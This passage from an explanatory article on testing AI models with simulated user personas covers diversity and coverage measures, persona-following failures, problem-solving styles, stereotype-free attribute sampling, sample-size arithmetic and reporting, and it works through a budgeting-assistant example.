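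The second measure is coverage, which shows whether the simulated users are too alike. Let A be the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, B the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and d the average distance between pairs of real conversations. Then

coverage = 1 − (A + B) / 2d,

with any negative result counted as 0.

Suppose the only feature is message length, and three real users write 5, 10 and 30 words per message. Three simulated users write 28, 30 and 32 words. All three are close to the real user who writes 30, so B is 1.3, but none resembles the two real users who write short messages, so A is 13.7. With d at 16.7, coverage is 0.55. If the simulated users wrote 6, 12 and 28 words instead, coverage would be 0.90.

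The table gives results for online shopping tasks with Qwen3-Next-80B as the simulated user. The combined score is a weighted average of the two measures.

| Users | Human-likeness | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard simulated users | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ten personas requested in a single prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Persona Policies before revision | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
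| Persona Policies after revision | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Real people | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Asking a model for ten varied personas barely helped. During the revisions, precise instructions replaced general traits such as "terse". For example, a user might be told to leave the order number out of the first message or to answer only one question at a time. Some users also had a situation that explained their behaviour, such as being a distracted commuter on a phone. The revised users' scores on Zhou and colleagues' similarity measure rose from 58 to 90 for disclosure, from 36 to 70 for clarification and from 23 to 76 for reactions to errors. Across all models and task types, the combined score rose by 33 to 62 points on a 100-point scale.

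Those gains are partly circular, because Chopra and colleagues selected the program with the same 19 numbers that they used to score it. They also ran an independent check, in which 16 people read 87 shopping conversations without knowing who had written the customer's side. The readers judged the Persona Policies users to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, close to the rate for actual people, compared with 46.5 per cent for the standard simulated users. But a convincing simulated customer may be easier or harder to help than a real one, as the failed attempt with GPT-5 mini shows. A tester would also need to check that the assistant succeeds about as often with simulated users as with people.

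Behaviour alone can greatly affect how often an assistant succeeds. Chopra and colleagues tested an assistant based on Gemma 4 31B with four deliberately difficult kinds of simulated user from earlier research. The assistant completed 65 per cent of the shopping tasks with standard users, but only 22.5 per cent with incoherent users, 20 per cent with confused ones and 15 per cent with sceptical or impatient ones. These users are probably much harder to help than most real customers, because GPT-5.2 succeeded with 63.6 per cent of the people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. They are useful for finding weaknesses but would give a poor estimate of average quality.

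Training on more varied users helped a little. The assistant succeeded with 21.3 per cent of the difficult users after training on conversations with standard users only, and with 25 per cent when the training also included conversations from Persona Policies. If the assistant attempted each of the 40 test tasks once with each kind of difficult user, that is six more successes in 160 conversations, five of them with confused users.

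### When the simulator ignores its profile

Detailed instructions are useful only if the simulated user follows them. In *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think*, Pruksachatkun, Wu and Xiong (2025) tested whether simulated shoppers looking for a laptop did so. Each shopper's profile had four parts: personality, ways of speaking, past experience and knowledge, and the details of the purchase. The purchase details included preferences and dealbreakers, meaning features that would make the shopper refuse a laptop.

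The shopper made at least one critical error in 65 per cent of 40 conversations. Some shoppers never mentioned what they wanted, some made a choice that contradicted their own preferences, and others failed to show the personality in their profile. The experiment used only one small model, Mistral-3.1-Small, though it had done better than proprietary models in a preliminary comparison. Current models may well be more reliable.

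A profile's goals and preferences are also easier to check than its personality. Judge models' ratings agreed closely with people's on whether a simulated shopper pursued its goal (a kappa of 0.9) and whether its final decision fitted its preferences (0.8), but less closely on personality (a correlation of 0.53). Testers can therefore be more confident that a simulated Maria didn't mention her card than that she was as impatient as her profile required.

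When the simulator ignores an instruction, the test can miss a failure by the assistant. Suppose an assistant asks about debts in 40 per cent of conversations. If Maria mentions the card only when asked, it will come up in 40 per cent of them. But if the simulator mentions it unprompted in 30 per cent of conversations, the card will come up in 58 per cent of all conversations (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). The tester should read the conversations, or have a model check them, and discard those in which Maria mentioned the card before being asked.

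### Goals and problem-solving styles

Every simulated user needs something to ask for, so most tests already contain a goal. In τ-bench the goal comes with the task, and software scores the assistant mainly by comparing the final order or booking with the correct one. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the software marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those marked as successes. Some participants may have missed a mistake in a record they could not see. But the software cannot record that a task was partly complete, or that a customer got what she asked for but would never use the service again.

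Researchers have done less work on how users' aims affect their experience of AI products. The closest evidence comes from GenderMag, the design method behind the persona in Hill and colleagues' experiment. *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles* (2025) explains that teams using GenderMag look for problems by considering five types of problem-solving style rather than people's gender identities. Each type covers a range of styles, with a persona called Abi at one end and one called Tim at the other. The method assumes that if a product suits both, it will also suit the people in between.

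In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) used the styles to study 1,016 people in 16 experiments. Each experiment tested one guideline for AI products, such as making clear why the system did what it did. Participants read about two versions of an office product, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. They rated each version on ten measures, including whether they would feel in control and trust the product. The researchers measured participants' styles with a 36-question survey and split participants into two groups at the median for each style.

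| Style | Abi | Tim | Differences in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Accepts it | 33 |
| Confidence with computers | Lower | Higher | 28 |
| Learning | Step by step | By tinkering | 24 |
| Gathering information | Comprehensively | Selectively | 19 |
| Motivation | Getting a task done | Enjoying technology | 8 |

In one example, people rated how far they would feel in control with a product that gave no explanation for its actions. The ratings had two peaks, one low and one high, which an average would have hidden. Attitude to risk accounted for part of the split: 61.3 per cent of those who would not feel in control were risk-averse, and 66.7 per cent of those who would were risk-tolerant.

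Some of the 112 differences are probably accidental. Five styles, 16 experiments, ten ratings and two versions of each product allow 1,600 comparisons, and about 80 of these would be significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The 112 include some results that were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. But by chance, people with Abi's style should give lower ratings than people with Tim's only about half the time, and they did so in 95 of the 112 cases. This is hard to explain by luck, even allowing for the tendency of one person's ratings to rise and fall together.

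Gender also predicted an individual's styles poorly. Half of the women (262 of 518) had three or more of Abi's styles, compared with about a third of the men (161 of 469). A tester who assumed that all the women were mostly like Abi and all the men mostly like Tim would be right for 58 per cent of them, compared with 57 per cent for a tester who assumed that everyone was mostly like Tim. Women and men did not differ in how they gathered information, so a test that varied only gender would miss the 19 differences linked to that style.

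Anderson and colleagues suggest that the styles may explain why women and men sometimes experience AI products differently. To confirm this, they would need to show that women and men with the same styles differ less. The results also may not apply to conversations with an assistant, because participants rated short descriptions of office software. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) cites a little evidence from actual use. In a study of an AI tool for understanding code, people who learn step by step were more likely than tinkerers to use its "Followup" feature.

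Development teams can use these styles to find problems before any user is involved. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025), three teams applied GenderMag to their own AI products: explanations for a game, a frost warning system for vineyards and an irrigation planner. At each step, they asked whether the persona would think of taking it, would take it, and would then know that it had worked. They found 83 problems specific to AI products, and their fixes covered 47 of them. Because the teams were judging what an imagined user would do, the count doesn't show how many real users would have had trouble.

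Only one of the five styles, motivation, is close to what Cooper meant by a goal, and it produced the fewest differences. The other four are closer to behavioural attributes. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that goals matter. Stated motives appeared to drive the discovery of failures, while demographic detail appeared to drive the variety of prompts.

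### What each attribute could expose in the budget test

In the budget test, each detail in Maria's profile could reveal a different failure:

| Kind of attribute | Detail | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic attribute | She is Hispanic | The assistant gives her worse advice than Emily |
| Circumstance | Her rent is due on the 1st and her main pay arrives on the 5th | The budget balances over the month but makes her late with the rent |
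| Behaviour | She mentions the card only if someone asks about debts | The assistant never asks |
| Behaviour | She leaves if it asks for more than three figures at once | It begins with a long list of questions |
| Behaviour | She reports totals that look wrong | It defends or repeats its mistake |
| End goal | She wants to clear the card within a year and a half | The repayment plan is too slow |
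| Experience goal | She doesn't want to feel told off | The assistant lectures her about card spending |

An assistant can easily miss the rent even if it adds up a month's income and bills correctly. If it tells Maria to put whatever is left at the end of the month towards the card, she won't have the $950 she needs on the 1st. A judge who didn't know the two dates would see nothing wrong with the plan.

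Maria's end goal can change the score even when the judge knows all about her debt. Suppose the assistant suggests paying $100 a month towards the card. The monthly interest rate is 2.25 per cent (27 ÷ 12), so $76.50 of the first payment goes on interest and only $23.50 reduces the debt. If she doesn't use the card again, she will need about 65 months to clear the $3,400 and will pay about $3,100 in interest. To meet her goal of clearing it in 18 months, she would have to pay about $232 a month. The $100 plan might suit someone who only wants to keep up with the payments, but it doesn't meet Maria's goal. A good assistant would tell her what her goal costs and check whether she can afford it in a month when she earns only $1,900.

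Behaviour determines whether the assistant gets that far. A standard simulated user would probably list her income, rent and card debt in the first message, and the assistant might produce an excellent plan. A simulated user who followed Maria's profile would leave out the card debt, and she would put her phone away if the assistant asked for seven numbers at once.

To find the cause of a failure, the tester can change one attribute and keep the others the same. In one set of conversations Maria volunteers the card debt, and in another she waits until the assistant asks. If the advice is good in the first set and poor in the second, the assistant can handle card debt but doesn't ask about it. If the advice is poor in both, getting the assistant to ask better questions won't be enough to fix it.

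## How should a tester choose attributes and build a set of profiles?

Varying one detail of Maria's profile can show why an assistant fails her, but a full test needs many profiles that differ in several ways. The tester has to state the aim, choose the attributes, set their values, have a model write the profiles, check them, run the conversations and report the results. The order matters because later steps can seldom correct an earlier mistake.

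### State the aim

A tester needs different sets of profiles for finding unequal treatment, finding harm and estimating average quality. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe the five methods they used to assemble groups of simulated users in twelve studies for companies and other partners. The table's last column gives the aim each method suits best.

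| Method | Who is in the group | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced comparison | Similar numbers from each group | Detecting unequal treatment |
| Targeted oversampling | Extra people from an important but uncommon group | Detecting unequal treatment, finding harm |
| Stress test | Extra people with problems that make the task harder | Finding harm |
| Broad coverage | People from many backgrounds, in no particular proportions | Finding harm |
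| Sampling from reference data | Groups in the proportions found among real people | Estimating average quality |

The tester should also name the task and the users, which are the first two items on a checklist by Batzner and colleagues. Nobody can judge whether profiles are representative without knowing whom they represent. For example, "low-paid workers in Texas who have credit card debt and want a monthly budget" is specific enough to compare with data, while "people who need help with money" is too vague.

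### Keep the attributes that could change the result

An attribute is worth varying if it could change what the user asks, which answer is right or how the assistant treats the user. Six attributes in the budget test meet this standard:

| Attribute | Levels | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Name and stated ethnicity | Hispanic, Black, white | The assistant's treatment |
| Card debt | $500, $3,400, $10,000 | The right answer |
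| Monthly income | Steady, varies by $400, varies by $800 | The right answer |
| Main goal | Avoid late fees, clear the card, save for a business | The request and the right answer |
| Disclosure | Volunteers the debt, mentions it if asked about bills, mentions it only if asked about debts | The request |
| Patience | Answers any number of questions, up to six at once, up to three at once | The conversation |

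A tester can leave out hobbies and cars, and can keep age and occupation the same in every profile, because each extra attribute that varies makes the test larger and reduces the number of real people each profile describes. The levels also have to make sense in combination. If one level of debt were "none", a ninth of the combinations would describe someone who wants to pay off a card with no balance.

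To find less obvious attributes, the tester can look at research on people. For *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 read the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies and record which attributes the researchers had linked to which outcomes. Given a question, their software finds the 20 most relevant studies and picks the attributes with the most links to both demographics and the outcome. For belief in false headlines, one attribute it picked was cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition.

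Ye and colleagues then simulated real survey respondents, using three of these attributes plus demographics. On software developers' opinions of AI tools, GPT-5.2's answers agreed with the real ones at a weighted kappa of 0.32, compared with at most 0.07 for profiles made in other ways. On whether governments should reduce income differences, the added attributes did not help GPT-5.2, and demographics alone gave the smallest average error. The right attributes therefore depend on the question, so no standard list will suit every test. The profiles are also only partly based on research, because most abstracts gave just the direction of an effect and GPT-5.2 supplied its strength.

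Two of Zhu and colleagues' studies tested attributes like Maria's. For an in-car assistant, they made four versions of each of 50 user profiles. The versions differed only in whether the user wanted the fastest route or no tolls, and whether they volunteered this preference or waited to be asked. When the task was to cancel a stop, the assistant satisfied volunteered preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often than those users waited to be asked about, with all three models that played the user. But when the task was to add a breakfast stop, the difference for users avoiding tolls ranged from −36 to +14 points, depending on the model. A tester should therefore try an important attribute on more than one task and with more than one simulator.

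The other study varied the goal. A home assistant satisfied people who put comfort first more often than people who wanted to run the air conditioning less, by 37 to 81 percentage points. Each goal had its own test of success, so the second goal may have been harder to achieve. Even so, a test in which everyone wanted comfort would have missed the assistant's lower success rate with the other group.

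### Fix the values before a model writes anything

If a language model chooses the attributes as it writes, it can pair them by stereotype. To avoid this, Tag-First, a tool by Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues, has software draw each person's attributes, or "tags", before a model writes the description. The tester lists the possible values and their probabilities in a configuration file, with a chatbot's help if needed. A language model then checks each description against its tags and discards it if fewer than 90 per cent of them are stated or clearly implied.

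Suppose a tester wants 1,000 profiles, of whom half are women and a tenth are nurses. The software draws gender without regard to occupation, so

P(woman | nurse) = P(woman) = 0.5,

and about 50 of the 100 nurses will be men. If a model chose the gender after reading "nurse", it might make 95 of them women. A comparison between nurses and engineers would then be largely a comparison between women and men, and the tester could not tell which difference the assistant had responded to.

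Drawing attributes with software protects against stereotypes only in the attributes drawn that way. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on an AI agent that runs on the user's own device, describes a pipeline for making training data in which software draws age, region and five personality scores. A model then invents the name, occupation, marital status, hobbies and worries, so it can still choose an occupation based on a stereotype about the region.

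Stereotypes can also return in the wording of the descriptions. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues generated 1,000 gender-balanced profiles and counted the adjectives. "Resilient" appeared 110 times for women and 45 times for men, "dynamic" 297 times for women and 151 for men, and "financial" 46 times for women and 75 for men. The researchers call the differences marginal because each is at most about two percentage points of all the adjectives, but a simulator given "resilient" more than twice as often for women may well portray them differently from men. A tester who doesn't need a narrative can skip the description and give the simulator only the tags.

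### When independent draws produce implausible people

Suppose 10 per cent of adults are under 25 and 20 per cent are retired. If a tester draws the two attributes independently, 2 per cent of the profiles will be retired people under 25. If ten unrelated pairs of attributes each produced implausible combinations at that rate, about 18 per cent of the profiles (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would contain at least one, even though each attribute's overall share was correct.

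In a test for unequal treatment, drawing attributes independently is useful because it stops one attribute from standing in for another, and the tester only has to remove impossible people. VERA-MH drew attributes independently, and clinicians then reviewed the results. If the aim is to estimate average quality, combinations of attributes have to be as common in the profiles as they are in reality.

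Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, a system for testing products on simulated users, draw attributes in sequence, so that each can depend on earlier ones. The probability of a value is proportional to

(its share in the whole population) × (an adjustment for the person's other attributes) × (1 if the combination is possible, 0 if not).

One of their examples is how well someone speaks English if English is their main language and they live in North America. The numbers here are invented:

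| Level of English | Share of everyone | Adjustment | Possible? | Probability for this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 5% | 20 | Yes | 89% |
| Fluent | 10% | 1 | Yes | 9% |
| Basic | 25% | 0.1 | Yes | 2% |
| None | 60% | 0.1 | No | 0% |

The adjustment makes "basic" rare, but only the last factor rules a value out. This keeps unusual people whom a filter that rejects everything improbable would remove. *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler way to do this. Fixed rules exclude cases such as an elementary school pupil who works as a lawyer. A model then labels the rest "natural", "rare but plausible" or "implausible", and the software keeps the first two. Whichever filter testers use, they should count its rejections by group, in case it discards male nurses more often than female ones.

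Another solution is to copy the combinations from real records. Ye and colleagues recommend sampling whole rows of anonymous census data, so that each profile's age, education and income come from the same person. Census data doesn't record whether someone would mention a credit card, so the tester needs another source for behavioural attributes.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* is a public set of American profiles that combines these ideas. A statistical model based on census data supplies facts such as age, location and name, along with personality traits, and language models write the text. The first version had 100,000 records, and *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) enlarged it to 6 million personas. The Korean version, however, treats some attributes as independent, partly because public data was limited, according to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona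 Data* (2026). An earlier audit of those attributes found that matching the official totals did not guarantee matching the combinations.

### Coverage or representativeness?

A set of profiles has good coverage if it spans the range of possible users, and it is representative if it matches their real proportions. Suppose 1 per cent of a budgeting assistant's users have serious debts and hide them. A set of 100 profiles based on randomly chosen users has a 37 per cent chance of including none of these people (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a tester looking for harm should include them deliberately.

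Since simply asking a model for varied people does little, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, a study from Google DeepMind, improved the program that writes the profiles instead of the profiles themselves. The program receives a short description of a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and two or three traits on which people should differ. It works in two stages:

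- **Placing people.** A language model writes a brief outline of each person in turn, which sets where that person falls on each trait. It can take the earlier people into account and avoid repeating them.
- **Filling in detail.** The model expands all the outlines into full profiles at the same time, which saves time.

Paglieri and colleagues improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. Each version generated 25 people per questionnaire, and another model, Gemma 3 27B, answered the questionnaire as each person. Each version's score came from six measures of how widely the answers were spread. After 500 rounds, the best programs also produced more varied people on ten questionnaires that the search had not used.

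Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 simulated people from each method with 1,000 real responses to a personality test. The first column of figures shows the share of simulated people who fall within the range of real ones, and the second shows the share of that range they cover. The third shows how far the simulated group's proportions are from the real ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Within the real range | Real range covered | Distance from real proportions |
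|---|---|---|---|
| Best Persona Generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 revised for diversity | 100.0% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 100.0% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| A name and nothing else | 100.0% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The program designed for coverage was also the most representative, even compared with profiles based on census data. According to Paglieri and colleagues, models playing the other profiles clustered around agreeable answers, so spreading the answers out also brought them closer to those of real people.

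This doesn't make the generator a substitute for census data. The comparison concerns personality, while the main strength of Nemotron-Personas is its demographics. The real responses came from an online personality test, whose takers may not be typical. Even the best generator missed more than a third of the real range. The most encouraging result for testers, though informal, is that some characters from the evolved generators lost their temper with a driver who had badly damaged their car, while those from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative.

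A tester who has good coverage can sometimes weight the results to make them representative. Suppose a set has 50 profiles from each of two groups, but the first group makes up 90 per cent of real users. Each profile in the first group then counts nine times as much as each profile in the second. The weighted average will be right if the profiles are realistic, but it will be only as precise as an average from about 61 equally weighted profiles. The tester also has to know the real proportions. Census data includes them for age and income, but probably nobody has measured how many people hide their debts from a budgeting assistant.

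### Check that the simulator follows the profile

A profile can pass every check of its text and still have no effect on the conversation. Li, Hao and colleagues tested ten behavioural attributes in surveys, chatbots, websites and apps. For each attribute in each setting, five simulated users had one behaviour in their profile and five had the opposite. A judge model scored the simulated user as behaving as instructed in 366 of 400 trials (91.5 per cent).

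That is a good result for a single attribute, but if a profile specifies four behaviours and the simulator follows each one 91.5 per cent of the time, independently, it will follow all four in only about 70 per cent of conversations. For the budget test, the tester could run five users who volunteer their card debt and five who conceal it, then read all ten conversations. If the two sets look alike, a larger test of disclosure would waste money.

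### How many conversations does the test need?

Six attributes with three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Testing every combination on four tasks, five times each, would take 729 × 4 × 5 = 14,580 conversations.

A balanced design with 18 profiles needs only 18 × 4 × 5 = 360. The tester picks the profiles so that each level of an attribute appears in six of them, and each pair of levels from two different attributes appears together in two. This is enough to estimate the separate effect of each attribute, but not the interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on another. The 18 profiles give 18 average scores, and estimating the overall average and the separate effects takes 13 of them. That leaves 5, but estimating the interactions between pairs of attributes would take 60.

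Suppose the assistant's advice scores 3 for users who owe $10,000 and hide it, and 6 for everyone else. Only two of the 18 profiles have both attributes. The six profiles that owe $10,000 average (4 × 6 + 2 × 3) / 6 = 5, and so do the six that hide their debts. The tester sees two drops of one point and may conclude that the assistant has two mild problems instead of one serious one. A tester who suspects such a combination should run all nine combinations of debt and disclosure, which takes 9 × 4 × 5 = 180 conversations.

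The number of conversations also has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about

n = 16 × s² / d²

independent conversations per group, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. If s is 1.2 and the tester wants to detect a difference of 0.3 points, n is 16 × 1.44 / 0.09 = 256. If both users send the same messages and their paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 51 pairs are enough (256 × 0.2).

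Five conversations with the same profile are not independent, because anything peculiar to that profile affects them all. If two conversations with the same profile have a correlation of r, running m conversations with each profile multiplies the total needed by 1 + (m − 1)r. The table shows what it takes to match 256 independent conversations when r is 0.1.

| Conversations per profile | Profiles needed per group | Total conversations per group |
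|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 5 | 72 | 360 |
| 20 | 38 | 760 |

The 18-profile design has six profiles per level and 20 conversations with each profile. The 120 conversations at each level provide only as much information as about 41 independent ones, so a tester can reliably detect differences of about 0.75 points but not 0.3.

Software can generate profiles easily, so adding profiles is usually better than repeating conversations with the same ones. In the budget test, the tester could run each of the 729 profiles once and divide the four tasks evenly among them. Each level of an attribute would then have 243 conversations, close to the 256 needed, and each pair of levels from different attributes would have 81. This takes twice as many conversations as the 18-profile design but a twentieth as many as the full one.

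Repeating some conversations is still useful for measuring how much the simulator varies between runs. Zhu and colleagues had 32 simulated workers answer the same questionnaire three times with each of two models. On a five-point scale, GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the same question differed by 0.19 points on average between runs, and GPT-4o mini's by 0.47. The two models' answers differed by 0.75. A tester who repeats conversations with only one simulator will therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

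### Compare the simulation with real users

More conversations make an estimate more precise, but they can't show whether real people would have behaved the same way. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested surveys, a shopping website and four chatbots without real users. For each application, they chose the 50 Nemotron profiles whose text was most similar to the application's description. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the users and then rated the application in character.

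The conversations revealed some believable faults in the chatbot. When a nail artist asked for non-toxic polish in jewel tones, the chatbot suggested nail polish remover and top coats, and the nail artist rated it 2 out of 7. Ratings of whether the users stayed in character were high throughout.

The simulated users' own ratings are harder to trust. The financial chatbot had the highest average rating of the four, although 46 of its 50 conversations reached the limit of eight turns. Choosing profiles by similarity can also leave out people who may need a chatbot's help more than those chosen. For the financial chatbot, Liu and colleagues give the example of an accounting clerk who knows several bookkeeping programs. A cleaner like Maria, whose profile contains little about finance, would be less likely to be chosen.

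Liu and colleagues leave the comparison with real users for future work. They cite a large replication of psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but exaggerated their size. If the same is true in tests of assistants, a simulation will be better at showing which group gets worse help than how much worse it is.

A tester can check this with a small human study that uses the same tasks and scoring. If the success rate among real users is 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 users and about 7 with 200. Fifty users are enough to show that a simulated success rate of 80 per cent is wrong, but not to detect an error of 5 points. The study should include the groups being compared, because Seshadri and colleagues found larger errors for some groups than for others.

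### What to report

Zhu and colleagues' reporting protocol covers several points that are easy to leave out:

- **Valid responses.** Each result comes with the number of usable answers behind it, and missing answers count separately from negative ones.
- **The unit of analysis.** If the same simulated person appears in two conditions, the analysis pairs the two scores. If people belong to groups, such as teams of workers, it resamples whole groups.
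- **Multiple comparisons.** Six attributes with three levels give 18 comparisons between levels, and about one of them will be significant by chance even if the assistant treats everyone alike. The tester should name the main comparison in advance and correct the others.
- **What the interval means.** A confidence interval describes variation within the simulation and does not include the difference between simulated and real people.

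One of their own results shows why the last point matters. They had 114 simulated workers answer a questionnaire as if their workplace were supportive, and again as if it were strained. The average difference was 3.85 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.84 to 3.87. The largest possible difference on the five-point scale was 4, so almost every simulated worker moved from one end to the other. The narrow interval reflects how alike their answers were, and real workers would hardly be so uniform.

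Testers should also report the results they get without profiles. In another of the studies, simulated clients considered revised versions of an accountant's contract. With profiles, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a version with new payment and liability terms 17.25 percentage points more often than one with new liability terms only. Without profiles, it accepted the first version 15.5 points less often than the second. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the profiles may not explain the whole reversal. But if profiles can change which option is accepted more often, readers need to see them. Batzner and colleagues recommend publishing the complete set of profiles and the code that generated them. Li, Hao and colleagues' software automatically records the sampling method, task version and model for each run.

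For the budget test, a short report with an invented result might read:

> We tested whether the assistant gives worse budgeting advice to users with Hispanic names than to users with white names. Software created one profile for each of the 729 combinations of six attributes, and each profile had one conversation. The debt levels and behaviours are invented, and the users do not represent our customers. Advice to users with Hispanic names scored 0.1 points lower (95 per cent interval: 0.3 lower to 0.1 higher; 243 conversations per group). The interval accounts only for chance variation in the simulation. We have not compared the simulated users with real ones.
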